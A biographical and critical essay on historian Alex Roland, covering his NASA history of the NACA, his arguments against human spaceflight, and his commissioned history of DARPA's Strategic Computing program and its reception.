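# Alex Roland: NASA historian, Duke historian of military technology and chronicler of DARPA's Strategic Computing program

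## Career: the Marine Corps, NASA and Duke

Alex Roland (born 1944) is an American historian of war and technology and a professor emeritus of history at Duke University. He served as an officer in the US Marine Corps, worked for eight years as a historian at NASA, and taught at Duke from 1981 to 2010. Newspaper readers are most likely to know him as a critic of human spaceflight. People interested in the history of artificial intelligence know him for *Strategic Computing* (2002), which he wrote with Philip Shiman. The book is a history of a program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Defense Department. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on the program, trying to develop machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason like a person.

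### Vietnam, graduate school and the first book

Roland graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1966 and joined the Marines. According to the Society for the History of Technology (SHOT), the main scholarly society in his field, he spent part of his service in Vietnam as an aide to a front-line surgeon. SHOT also says he first began asking historical questions during his years as an officer. He earned a master's degree at the University of Hawaii in 1970 and then entered the doctoral program at Duke.

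His supervisor there was Theodore Ropp, a military historian whose survey *War in the Modern World* was a familiar textbook. Roland finished his dissertation, "A Triumph of Natural Magic", in 1974. It covers underwater warfare in the age of sail, from the battle of Lepanto in 1571, the last great fight between fleets of oared galleys, to the end of the American Civil War in 1865. Natural magic was a Renaissance name for the art of producing marvels by hidden but natural causes, and its practitioners liked to describe marvels such as boats that could travel under water.

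The dissertation became his first book, *Underwater Warfare in the Age of Sail* (Indiana University Press, 1977), which many lists, including SHOT's, date to 1978. It covers both vessels and weapons, and Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, picks out five of the inventors Roland discusses. William Bourne, an English gunner and writer on mathematics, described a submersible boat in 1578. Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutchman in the service of James I, had one rowed beneath the surface of the Thames in the 1620s. David Bushnell built the one-man *Turtle*, whose pilot failed to attach a charge to a British warship in New York harbor in 1776. Robert Fulton, the steamboat builder, offered submarines and mines to the French and then mines to the British. Samuel Colt, who also made revolvers, demonstrated mines that he could detonate remotely by electric current. Such devices first did serious damage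 in the Civil War, when they sank 29 ships by Rasor's count.

The idea of attacking a ship from below was nearly three centuries old before it mattered much to any navy. Part of the reason was technical. A hand-cranked boat is slow, the air inside runs out, and gunpowder is hard to light under water. But inventors also needed a government to pay them, and the leading naval powers had little reason to encourage a cheap weapon that threatened their expensive ships. Historians of technology call the extreme form of the technical explanation technological determinism, the view that technology drives historical change whatever people choose. They call the extreme form of the political explanation the social construction of technology, the view that people, interests and politics decide which technologies come into being and what form they take.

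Roland has kept returning to that disagreement, including in the titles of two later articles, "Was the Nuclear Arms Race Deterministic?" (2010) and "Is Military Technology Deterministic?" (2020). On Duke University's *Alex Roland, Professor Emeritus* page, he says that technology has shaped war and war has altered technology. The cases he has studied include chariots in the second millennium B.C., Greek fire (the incendiary weapon of medieval Byzantium), and the computers and aircraft of the twentieth century.

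### A historian inside an agency

Roland joined the NASA History Office in 1973, a year before he received his doctorate, and stayed until 1981. NASA had created the office in 1959, when the agency was about a year old. Its historians collect papers before other offices discard them, interview engineers and managers, compile chronologies, and answer questions from staff, Congress and the press. They also write books or commission them from outside scholars, and NASA publishes them in its own series.

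Such books are commissioned histories, which means the institution they describe pays for them. The author gets a salary or a contract, access to files that outsiders cannot see, and help from officials whose employer approves of the project. But the institution may also decide which files the author sees, who reads the drafts, and whether the book appears at all. It is probably rare for an institution to openly order an author to change a conclusion, but a historian who has spent years among the people in the story and hopes for another contract may change it without being told. A reader therefore has to ask who controlled access and who had the last word on the conclusions.

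Roland was an employee at NASA, but when he later wrote about DARPA under contract, he was a tenured professor with a salary from elsewhere, which removed at least one kind of pressure. *The Way of the Ship* (2007), his maritime history of America with W. Jeffrey Bolster and Alexander Keyssar, also began with a sponsor. It is part of a two-book project created by the American Maritime History Project, an independent body with an office at the US Merchant Marine Academy.

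Two books from Roland's time at NASA were published in 1985, after he had left. *Model Research* is his history of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the research body that NASA replaced. *A Spacefaring People* is a collection he edited. It came from a conference on the history of space activity at Yale on February 6 and 7, 1981, according to Duke University's *Alex Roland* list of publications.

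Roland calls his eight years at NASA "stimulating and rewarding", but says he has come to believe the agency lost its way after the Apollo moon landings. Criticizing it became a second career of sorts, which he describes as separate from his scholarship and teaching.

### Teaching at Duke

Duke hired him back in 1981 as an associate professor with tenure. Duke University's *Alex Roland* page of appointments lists him as a full professor from 1987 and emeritus from 2010. He also held three visiting posts. In 1988–89 he was Harold K. Johnson Professor at the Military History Institute of the US Army War College, and in 1994–95 he was a fellow at the Dibner Institute for the History of Science and Technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2001–02, 35 years after graduating from the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, he returned there as Dr. Leo Shifrin Professor of Naval-Military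 History.

Sources disagree about how long Roland chaired Duke's history department. The biography that the U.S. House of Representatives printed with his October 2003 testimony on human spaceflight lists him as chair from 1995 to 2000. Duke's own list has him only as acting chair, in 1995–96, and as associate chair in 1993–94 and 2005–06. He probably began as acting chair and stayed on, and the university's database missed the later appointment. It would have been rash to claim four extra years as chair before Congress when his colleagues would have known the claim was false. However, Duke's record supports only the first year.

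Historians of technology rarely chaired history departments. Roland (2025), in *A SHOT Dilemma*, the text of a talk he gave at MIT in June 2024, recalls a conversation with Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power systems whom he calls his mentor in the field. Hughes knew of only one regular history department in the United States that had ever chosen a historian of technology to lead it. Roland does not name the department, so it may or may not have been Duke's. He tells the story to show that the field had not reached the mainstream of the profession.

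Roland taught military history and the history of technology. For most of his career his military history course covered the Western experience, but he later turned it into a comparative history of war across the world. This was a substantial change. A course on Western warfare can treat the development from the phalanx to the tank as one story, with new weapons as the obvious cause of each stage. When the course includes other societies, the teacher may also have to explain why the same weapon had different results in different places.

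Roland taught his students a narrower definition of technology than the everyday one. He defined it as what people do when they use a tool or machine, and a technique for handling it, to apply force that changes the material world for their own purposes. Using a plow or a musket qualifies, but using a filing system or a legal procedure does not, because the thing it changes is not material. Such a definition would understandably appeal to a military historian, who studies force applied to material things. It fits software less well, though a program that steers a vehicle would qualify.

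The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Alex F. Roland* page lists 29 people whose doctoral dissertations he supervised. They include Philip Shiman, his co-author on the DARPA book; Wayne Lee, a military historian who went on to teach at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill; and Mar Hicks, a historian of computing whose *Programmed Inequality* (2017) shows how Britain pushed women out of the computer work they had dominated. At least one, Gail Yoshitani, is an army colonel. SHOT notes the range of fields his former students work in, with some making careers in gender studies and agricultural history, and takes it as a mark of his generosity as a teacher.

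Besides Duke, Roland taught at Chapel Hill and at the armed services' own schools, including the Air War College. He shared authorship of *Men in Arms* with Richard Preston and Sydney Wise. The textbook, on warfare and Western society, was in its fifth edition by 1991. He also wrote *War and Technology* (2016), part of a series of very short introductions for general readers.

### The Society for the History of Technology

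The Society for the History of Technology (SHOT) is small, but it has played a large part in Roland's working life. Melvin Kranzberg and a few colleagues founded it in 1958, and Kranzberg became its first secretary and the first editor of its journal, *Technology and Culture*. As Roland tells it, the founders wanted to show scholars and the public that technology was an important historical force. They needed their own society because they did not think they could do this inside the History of Science Society, where most members regarded technology as applied science. By his figures, SHOT now has about 1,500 members, half as many as the History of Science Society and far fewer than the American Historical Association's 10,000.

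He served a term on its executive council and four years as secretary, and became president in 1995. That same year, having just returned from MIT, he took over the Duke history department. During his presidency the journal changed editors, and the society raised money and set up several new prizes. In his presidential address in London, he asked members to write for people who did not already believe that technology matters. By 2003 he was also vice president of the Society for Military History.

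In 2023 the Society for the History of Technology (SHOT) gave Roland the Leonardo da Vinci Medal, its highest award, fifty years after he first became involved with the society. It cited four reasons: his scholarship, his service to SHOT, his influence as an educator, and his work as a public expert on military and aerospace history. The citation's adjectives should not carry much weight, because they are praise from colleagues honoring a past president of their own society. The four reasons are easier to check, because each rests on books, offices, students or broadcasts that anyone can look up.

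The public work is the least usual of the four for an academic historian. Roland appeared for many years on the PBS *NewsHour*, American public television's evening news program, and wrote opinion pieces for newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Orlando Sentinel*, whose readers live near the launch pads at Cape Canaveral. Although Roland was a scholar of military technology, he reached the press mainly as a former NASA historian. Duke University's *Alex Roland* news page lists eight items of press commentary between December 2013 and January 2023, seven of them about spaceflight. The eighth, from 2014, concerns the US military's efforts to adapt to unconventional warfare.

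Roland was about 79 when he received the medal, and he has continued to publish. His most recent book, *Delta of Power* (2021), is a history of the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces, arms makers, legislators and researchers with a shared interest in military spending. He delivered his medal address in Los Angeles on October 28, 2023, and *Technology and Culture* printed a revised version the following year as "A Centrifugal Maelstrom?". In it he reviews his fifty years in SHOT and worries about what has happened to the word "technology". He returned to this complaint in his MIT talk of June 2024, where he said more about the society's own part in the problem.

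In 2025 Roland reviewed a book on national security and the regulation of knowledge in postwar America for *Isis*, the leading journal in the history of science. That year he also wrote a survey of technology and warfare from prehistory to the present for *Metode*, a journal of the University of Valencia. He arranges the survey by where people fight (on land, at sea, in the air and in space) and by three periods, each defined by its dominant source of power.

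## The NACA history and the case against human spaceflight

Roland's largest task at NASA was to write the history of its predecessor, the NACA. Congress set up the committee in 1915 to direct research on flight, and in 1958 it became the core of NASA. Walter Bonney, a former head of public affairs for both agencies, had begun the book in retirement and drafted three chapters when he died in 1975. Roland took over the project, went through 480 boxes of records, and wrote a different book from the one Bonney had planned. NASA published it in two volumes in 1985, with the narrative in the first and the laws, budgets and documents in the second.

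### The NACA as a model

In *Model Research*, Roland (1985) asks how the NACA worked as an institution and whether it deserved its reputation. NACA staff published more than 16,000 reports and won or shared the Collier Trophy, the main American prize in aeronautics, five times. Vannevar Bush, who organized much of American science in the Second World War, copied the NACA's structure for the National Defense Research Committee in 1940. In the 1970s many people in aeronautics wanted to bring the NACA back.

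The NACA answered directly to the president rather than through a department. Roland finds that this independence, which in theory freed its experts to plan research for the whole country, mostly left them insecure. Without a solid political base, the leaders in Washington spent much of their effort courting allies and fighting off proposals to abolish or merge the committee. They became cautious, promoted themselves, and deferred to their clients in the armed services and the aircraft industry. Manufacturers at first had no say in the committee's decisions but eventually dominated them.

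The staff and the equipment also shaped the research. The NACA hired young engineers straight from college, trained them in its own style, and valued teamwork above brilliance. Its early success came from wind tunnels, in which engineers blow air past a model to measure the forces on it. The tunnels kept the laboratories working on aerodynamics when engines, structures and helicopters deserved as much attention. As Roland put it, "the wind tunnels also used the NACA." This comes close to technological determinism, though the tunnels had this influence only because the committee had paid for them and needed results to show Congress.

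Roland opens the book by asking why Americans, who invented the airplane, had to catch up with Europe. In the 1890s Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a powered model almost a mile. He then built a full-size version with $50,000 from the government. It crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the newspapers ridiculed him. The Wrights had worked out their design through careful study and wind-tunnel tests, but the public took them for bicycle mechanics who had succeeded where science had failed. The Smithsonian closed Langley's laboratory, the universities did almost nothing, and the military got no regular appropriation for aviation until 1911, when the navy received $25,000. Europeans saw the Wrights' work as research and built laboratories to continue it. The same machine therefore led to opposite policies in America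 and Europe, which is hard to explain if technology alone drives events.

NACA veterans and historians read the book in draft, and some objected strongly. One veteran guessed that Roland found the committee's failings more exciting than its successes. Roland printed the remark in his preface and admitted there was "more than a little truth" in it. He explained that, as a "kept historian", he had wanted to prove that an official history could be critical. The self-praise in the headquarters files had also irritated him, and he thought that almost everyone who knew enough to criticize the NACA had a reason to keep quiet. The aviator James Doolittle, the NACA's last chairman, wrote the foreword. He called the NACA "an undeniable success", which he credited to its freedom from politics, but still recommended the book.

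NASA's willingness to publish the history is evidence that its historians could criticize. But the NACA had been gone for 27 years, and an official history equally critical of the shuttle would have been a stronger test. The choice of sources is a bigger weakness. Roland relied mainly on headquarters files, where a historian will naturally find a lot of politics. He says that people in the laboratories were shielded from Washington politics and saw the research differently. He did look at some laboratory records, and believed that more of them would have added to his conclusions without changing them.

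His other work for the agency was more modest. He edited the papers from the 1981 Yale conference on early spaceflight and compiled a guide to research in NASA history, which The Online Books Page's *Books by Alex Roland* lists in 1983 and 1984 editions.

### The shuttle on its own terms

Roland's complaint that NASA lost its way after Apollo began with the space shuttle and the space station. He gave a paper on the history of the space station idea in 1983, the year before President Reagan approved a station. In November 1985 *Discover* published his article "The Shuttle, Triumph or Turkey?" Two months later the shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. Roland attached the article to his 2003 Senate testimony, so the full text is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *NASA* (2003).

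In the article, Roland judges the shuttle by the promise that had sold it, cheap access to space. In 1972 NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, predicted that launches would cost under $10 million each and cargo $100 a pound, or $25.8 million and $258 in 1985 dollars. Roland used what he considered the most reasonable of five Congressional Budget Office estimates, which left out development costs and came to $108 million a launch and $1,662 a pound with a full load. Apollo's Saturn rocket had cost $1,677 a pound. The shuttle could not yet carry a full load, and at its actual capacity the cost was $2,298 a pound.

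Roland blames the shuttle's problems on a bargain that NASA made in 1971 and 1972. The agency had wanted a fully reusable vehicle, which would have cost $10 billion or more to develop, but the White House budget office would not pay for it. NASA settled for a design with a disposable fuel tank, which cost about half as much to develop but more to fly. The Air Force demanded a large cargo capacity and wings that would let the craft land from almost any orbit, but contributed no money. NASA still expected the shuttle to pay for itself, because it planned on 60 flights a year by 1985 and its consultants put the break-even point at a little over 30, but the shuttle flew only five times in 1984. NASA had also saved weight by removing the crew's escape rockets, and time and money by testing the shuttle only when it was fully assembled.

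Roland gives two replies from supporters of the shuttle. James Nolan, a retired NASA engineer, thought that penny-pinching had crippled the vehicle and that Americans "got the Shuttle they deserved." George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA in the 1960s, had argued that a shuttle might create the traffic it needed to pay its way. Roland calls this reasoning circular. That is a little unfair, since railroads did create traffic, although they did so by offering low prices.

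In 1985 Roland still called the shuttle the most sophisticated spacecraft ever flown and did not ask NASA to stop using it. He was harsher after the Challenger accident. In *Priorities in space for the USA*, Roland (1987) urged NASA to cancel both the space station and the replacement for the lost orbiter, and to develop new launch vehicles instead. He described the shuttle as one of a series of "space spectaculars", practical only for a few specialized missions. The government went ahead with both the station and the replacement.

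On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. Roland told a Senate subcommittee that April that the shuttle was "a death trap and a budgetary sinkhole." In October he told the House Science Committee that one astronaut had died for every eight flights. That is correct, with 14 deaths in 113 flights, but it makes the risk of an accident sound higher than it was. Two flights had ended in disaster, which is still a terrible rate of about one in 57.

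His estimate of the cost of a flight had also risen. In April 2003 he put it at $1 billion, or $1.7 billion with a share of development costs. At the same hearing, Marcia Smith of the Congressional Research Service gave an average of $400 million to $500 million and said an extra flight added only $115 million. The $115 million figure is the right one for deciding whether to add a flight in a given year. Roland was asking whether to have the program at all, so he needed the full cost, but his estimate was still about twice Smith's average. He offered the senators a citation for his estimate but did not name the source at the hearing.

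Brian Chase, who headed the National Space Society, a group that promotes space exploration, argued for continuing shuttle flights on practical grounds. Most of the remaining parts of the space station were waiting in Florida, and only the shuttle could carry them. He and Roland agreed that astronauts should eventually travel in a small vehicle while other rockets carried the cargo. The shuttle flew until 2011.

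### Prestige, and what people are for

Roland argues that NASA kept flying people, despite the shuttle's poor value, for the sake of prestige. In *The lonely race to mars* (2019), a chapter that seems to date from a 1992 edition of the same book, he calls prestige the primary argument for human spaceflight from the beginning. He says in Duke Today's *JFK's Memory Still Used to Support Space Program* (2003) that Apollo was worth its $25 billion because it achieved a political purpose in the Cold War, though it had little scientific merit. But by his account, the Soviets had given up the race by about 1966, and Kennedy's assassination had made the program untouchable. In his view, NASA then treated a one-time demonstration as a model and sought to repeat it on Mars.

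Michael Griffin, an aerospace engineer who became NASA's administrator in 2005, made what was in effect an argument from prestige. Griffin (2003), in *Prepared Statement of Dr. Michael D. Griffin*, defends human spaceflight on the grounds that America should lead an expansion into space that he considers inevitable. If he is right that it is inevitable, a country that waits for a cheaper rocket may lose its place. Roland had heard such warnings before. He told the Senate that, ten years earlier, a NASA administrator had warned him that Japan would take the lead. China put its first astronaut in orbit on October 15, 2003, the day before Roland and Griffin testified to the House.

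Roland then argues that machines do the useful work better. Once people are aboard, he says, the main purpose of a flight becomes getting them home alive, which limits where the craft can go, how long it can stay and what risks it can take. In the House Science Committee's *The Future of Human Space Flight* (2003), he cites a rule of thumb from George Low, a senior manager on Apollo, that a crew multiplies the cost of a mission by ten. The multiple may be higher for Mars. Smith told the Senate that estimates for a human mission ran from about $10 billion to $400 billion, and guessed that a robotic probe cost about $100 million. Roland also estimated that NASA had spent two-thirds of its money on human flight, and said that the most important returns after Apollo came from satellites and probes.

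Chase replied that a robot on another planet may not notice what is behind it unless someone tells it to turn around. He added that scientists on Earth would not hand their laboratories over to robots. Matthew Koss, a physicist whose experiments had flown on three shuttle missions, gave the House committee more direct evidence. He studied how molten materials solidify when gravity does not disturb them. An astronaut was originally going to run eight tests, but after a change of schedule the equipment ran under remote control and completed 63. His work also counts against Roland's claim to the Senate that he had found no shuttle research in refereed scientific journals apart from studies of the human body. Koss thought that the shuttle had produced important science, and that nearly all of it could have been done without a crew.

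Bruce Murray, a planetary scientist at the California Institute of Technology, accepted much of this and still wanted to send people to Mars. According to the American Institute of Physics news report *Should Mars be Human Space Flight Objective?* (2003), he told the committee that the purpose of such a mission should be to find out whether people could live and work there, and never science. No robot can settle that question. Griffin added the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that settlements elsewhere would insure humanity against a catastrophe on Earth. Comparing the cost of people and machines does not address either man's argument, because it assumes that both would be sent for the same reason. Roland said he lost track of what a Mars mission was for. All five witnesses, including Roland, accepted that the main reason for human exploration is the impulse to explore, so they disagreed mostly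 about how much to pay for it, and when.

### Leif Ericson and the barnstormers

Supporters of human spaceflight often compare it to the voyages of Columbus, who found something other than what he was looking for. Roland thinks Leif Ericson is the better comparison. The Norse reached North America about five centuries before Columbus but lacked the ships and support to settle there permanently. Roland told the Senate that Apollo likewise reached the moon without the technology to stay. He developed the comparison in a 2009 article, "Ships for this new ocean".

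He also compared astronauts to barnstormers, the stunt pilots of the 1920s who could fly but had not found much use for it. Senator Sam Brownback, who chaired the hearing, asked whether people would discover the uses by going. Roland said that people had been going for 40 years and had learned what worked, which was unmanned satellites and probes. In *Model Research* he had already written that barnstorming before the First World War did little to advance aviation. Europe got ahead by paying for laboratories, and he gave NASA similar advice, to limit or stop the flights and spend the money on better launch vehicles. He expected an economical one to take ten to twenty years. Chase made a broader historical claim, that societies which push their frontiers outward prosper and those which stop decline, but offered no cases to test it.

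### From "not yet" to "leave it to Elon Musk"

In 2003 Roland argued for delaying human spaceflight. He told the Senate that he did not oppose it in general and expected people to reach Mars someday. His later comments, many of them timed to anniversaries and accidents, are less open to the idea. Reporters and editors tend to want a former NASA historian on such dates, and short opinion pieces have little space for qualifications.

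In *Mars is still elusive* (January 2016), Roland quoted estimates of $100 billion to $1 trillion for a human mission to Mars and saw no good reason to spend it, though he thought an international project might be worth doing for the sake of cooperation, even if it never reached Mars. In Duke Today's *Apollo 11 Was An Extraordinary Accomplishment Worthy of Celebration* (2019), he calls the moon landings a dead end. He says the shuttle cost more than $1 billion a flight, and puts the space station at over $100 billion to build and $3 billion a year to run. In Duke Today's *Challenger, Columbia Tragedies A Reminder Not to Send Humans to Space* (2023), he says any useful mission "can be done better" by machines, and calls sending people to Mars in the foreseeable future a stunt that should be left to Elon Musk.

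Roland's 2003 case depended on the lack of a safe and affordable way to reach orbit, and access to orbit has improved more than his later comments suggest. In 2016 he credited Musk's company SpaceX with showing how to lower the cost of spaceflight, but in 2023 he complained that NASA still flew the same kind of liquid-fuel rocket that launched John Glenn in 1962. By then SpaceX had been reusing its boosters for almost six years. Roland also doubts a Mars mission because of radiation, weightlessness and the length of the trip, which are still good reasons. As of late 2026, nobody has flown to Mars, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. American astronauts now ride to the space station in a small SpaceX capsule while their supplies go up separately, much as Roland recommended to the Senate.

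## The DARPA commission and the history of Strategic Computing

DARPA commissioned Roland to write the history of Strategic Computing in the 1990s, while the program was winding down. Unlike the NACA, the agency still existed, and some of the people he would be writing about still worked there.

### A commission from DARPA

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the commission before the program, because Roland thought readers needed to know about it to judge the rest. Two historians of science and technology, I. Bernard Cohen and Merritt Roe Smith, sat on a DARPA panel overseeing the project and recommended him. Keith Uncapher, a computer scientist with long ties to the agency, approached him in March 1992. Roland proposed to write a 400-page history in three years, with Philip Shiman as his research associate.

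On November 11, 1992, Roland, Shiman and Uncapher met Stephen Squires, who directed the DARPA office funding the history. Squires wore a permanent membership card to Disney World on a chain around his neck. He told them that the world was in a "Seldon crisis", a term from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a small colony must survive a series of crises so that civilization can recover after a galactic empire falls. He implied that computer researchers were solving such a crisis. Roland writes that it would have been prudent to walk away, but he and Shiman were too curious. Squires wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story from the interviewees' point of view. The historians said they would need other evidence. Roland later thought that each side had left believing the other had given in.

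Duke and DARPA's agents took eight months to agree on a contract. Duke insisted that the historians owed DARPA only their "best effort" to understand and explain the program, so that they would be paid for honest work whatever they concluded. DARPA's agents wanted the contract to require an acceptable manuscript, which would have let the agency keep rejecting one it disliked. The deadlock ended when DARPA's side changed subcontractors and the new one quickly signed on Duke's terms. Eighteen months later the subcontractor changed again and the argument started over. The second contract, signed on February 19, 1995, required best efforts but also the buyer's approval before publication.

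By then Squires had lost his post. His permanent successor, Howard Frank, soon decided to cancel the project. Frank thought the history was worth writing but that DARPA should not sponsor it, because a favorable book would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. This is a fair description of the sponsor's problem with commissioned history. Frank relented after meeting the historians, then changed his mind again. Roland heard that enough money was already on its way to finish the work, but nobody would confirm it in writing, so he ended the project himself. He found out afterwards that the money had already run out. He and Duke covered the shortfall, with help from two senior administrators' discretionary funds. The break cost him money, but it probably also reduced DARPA's influence over what he wrote.

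Shiman left when the funding stopped. In almost four years he had done most of the research, conducted most of the interviews, alone or with Roland, and drafted four of the ten chapters. These were chapters 5, 7, 8 and 9, on parallel computers, the robot vehicle, the program's middle years and its disappearance. The title page credits "Alex Roland with Philip Shiman", which seems to understate Shiman's contribution a little, though Roland takes responsibility for the book's conclusions.

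### Records and interviews

DARPA never openly refused the historians a file, but it never gave them the full access it had promised. Roland did not think officials were hiding anything. They believed they already knew the story and could not see why anyone would want the documents. When he and Shiman asked for email, people usually laughed. One office had abandoned most of a roomful of boxed records when the agency moved in the early 1990s. Lynn Conway, the engineer who had turned the plan into a working program, brought stacks of documents to an interview but would not let the historians look at them because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Squires kept 60 to 70 boxes of government papers in a contractor's storeroom and treated them as his own. He allowed visits only when he was there, so Shiman went back secretly and looked through some of the boxes.

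Roland got better documents from former DARPA employees than from the agency itself. Many had taken their files home, despite the federal rules on records, and kept them in garages, attics and basements. Ronald Ohlander, who had managed the AI research, gave Roland all his email from his years at the agency.

The two men also conducted more than 70 interviews. The veterans talked happily about technology but rarely criticized each other on the record. At one meeting, the project's advisers dismissed a document the historians had relied on, saying that its writers had slanted it for Congress. The historians asked whether any of the program's documents was truthful. The advisers found the question intriguing and could not think of one. Roland noticed that their answer was convenient, because if no document is reliable, the participants' memories become the best evidence.

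Roland and Shiman checked their claims by giving weight to recollections that participants had in common, and by looking for documents to confirm what people said and people to confirm what documents said. They also went to AI conferences and DARPA meetings to learn what was plausible, and sent the draft to participants for criticism. Nearly all these checks depended on the same circle of people, so if everyone in it believed something flattering and false, the historians could easily have missed it.

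They had difficulty establishing even a fact as basic as the program's cost. They never found an accounting of the program during their research, so in May 1998 Roland filed a freedom-of-information request. Two months later the Defense Department sent him two undated lists. One itemized $41,817,979.00 for the fiscal years 1983 to 1986, and the other $958,599,796.68 for 1984 to 1993. Together they come to $1,000,417,775.68, but the evidence supports only "about $1 billion," because the lists do not show whether the money had been spent or only committed, and secret funds also passed in and out of the budget. A former DARPA budget manager estimated that the secret money coming in about equaled the secret money going out, but Roland had no document to confirm it.

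### Push, pull and the missing part

Roland traces the program to four things that coincided in the early 1980s. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the basic protocols of the internet, believed that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for major advances and that together they could produce machine intelligence. President Reagan wanted to spend more on defense research. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation program to build intelligent computers, which alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. And Kahn's boss, Robert Cooper, knew how to sell a program in Washington.

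Kahn pictured the work as a pyramid, with research tools and services at the bottom, then chips, then computer architecture, then AI, and machine intelligence at the top. He wanted to fund promising research at every level and see what uses emerged, an approach called technology push. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for specific products, so he preferred demand pull, in which a promised product determines the research. The program promised a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles. When research disappointed, Kahn's approach let him move the money elsewhere, but Cooper's vehicle still needed software that could detect the road by a set date, even if nobody yet knew how to write it. The plan published in October 1983 included both approaches without reconciling them. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left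 within months of each other in 1985, and Roland counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program.

All three products depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Existing ones ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA wanted a general-purpose system that could serve every application and run 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. It hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one, and neither did. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, told both to expect no more support once their contracts ran out. He compared DARPA's usual approach to swimming toward a fixed point against the current, and said he would rather surf, which meant waiting for a promising technology and then backing it. In the late 1980s, he thought that technology was parallel computing, in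 which many processors share a task.

Computer vision also fell short. The army's vehicle might detect the edge of a road in one test and miss it in the next. Shadows, dirt on the pavement, and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac all caused errors.

Other parts of the program did well. Speech recognition systems could recognize 10,000 words from any speaker in moderate noise, and the research on written language also met its goals. The navy got two useful planning systems. A service called MOSIS combined chip designs from many researchers in a single production run, so a university group could afford to test a design on a real chip. The best-known machine was the Connection Machine, which had as many as 64,000 small processors, though its maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994.

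A program called DART helped plan military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland reports a claim that DART alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but he appropriately doesn't endorse it. The claim has since grown. In Gwern Branwen's *ARPA and SCI* (2018), a long review of Roland's book, the claim is that DART justified the cost of the whole program. Branwen also cites an article in which Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director during the war and hardly a neutral judge, says that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI research.

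By the early 1990s DARPA had given up on machine intelligence and turned to high performance computing, meaning very fast machines for scientific and engineering problems. It never publicly explained what had happened to the original goal. Roland concludes that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection." This could mean that managers failed to fit together parts that worked, or that one of the parts did not exist. His evidence mostly supports the second reading. Better managers might have wasted less time, but they would still have had no general expert system to install. Roland comes close to saying this on his last page, where he writes that the builders of the Apollo spacecraft had their components in hand or within reach, but that researchers must first invent theirs and cannot plan in advance how to connect them.

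He also wants Congress to require a review after any program on this scale. DARPA may fail in 85 percent of its attempts, he notes, so it has often made grand promises and then said little about the results. He nevertheless thinks the program probably spent its money as well as most government research, and better than much of it. These views are compatible, because even a reasonable gamble with $1 billion of public money deserves an honest report on how it turned out.

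### The reviews

In *Computer technology*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic (2003) admired the book as history but found it frustrating as a guide to policy. He corrected its claim that Reagan practically doubled defense spending in his first year; the increase was 18 percent, or 9 percent after inflation. Alic also wanted to know what DARPA and other agencies were already spending on similar work. The lack of that figure is probably the book's most damaging gap, because without it nobody can tell how much difference $1 billion made.

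Alic also complained that he finished the book unsure what to make of the program, whereas *Model Research* had built up a clear picture of the NACA. The last chapter gives a verdict, but it is so heavily qualified that his confusion is understandable. Roland meant to let readers judge for themselves, which is easier for those who already know the subject. Alic thought it misleading to call the program a failure, because its goals were so varied and new military systems take 15 to 20 years to reach the field.

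In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, Jonathan Bowen (2004) recommended the conclusion to readers short of time but called the book "very inward looking." The book leaves out Esprit and Alvey, the European and British computing programs of the same decade, which would have made useful comparisons because Roland's argument is partly about whether DARPA's way of working was special. Bowen also wondered what might have happened if the program had funded networking instead of AI. Roland too calls networking the great gap in the program, but Barry Leiner, who managed networking at DARPA, had chosen to keep it out and, according to Branwen, did not need the money.

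James Cortada's review of *Strategic Computing*, which a blog reposted in 2012, is more favorable. Cortada, a historian of business computing who worked at IBM, says the authors appear to have seen all the relevant materials, but the book's preface explains at length that they had not.

Branwen disagrees with the book more fundamentally. He thinks Roland and Shiman pay too much attention to managers and too little to what was technically possible. In his view, expert systems failed because they broke down as they grew and could not handle raw images and sound, and no change of director would have fixed that. He is right about expert systems, though the book contains most of the evidence for his case, and Roland concedes that the story appears to be "driven by the technology." Managers had more influence over which projects survived. Squires protected the parallel computers through several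 budget cuts, and they became the program's most visible success.

### Neural networks and the verdicts of 2002

In their introduction, Roland and Shiman mention "the new connectionism", an attempt to model computers on the brain's network of neurons, and say that it "lost salience" before the program ended. They bring it up mainly as another sense of the word "connection", and later note that Schwartz gave some money to neural network research. "Lost salience" is a reasonable description of fashion in the early 1990s, but neural networks, rather than the expert systems that get most of a chapter, later became the basis of modern AI.

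The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Vincent Carchidi (2025), in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, puts its training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The improved Connection Machine of 1988 sustained 2 to 10 billion operations a second on large problems, so training AlexNet on it would have taken between 18 months and seven and a half years. In 1996 Intel and Sandia National Laboratories reached Squires's goal of a trillion operations a second, which would have cut the time to about five days. These rough figures ignore limits on memory and communication between processors, but they suggest that the hardware was nearly ready within a few years of the program's end. Researchers still lacked huge collections of labeled pictures and reliable ways to train large networks.

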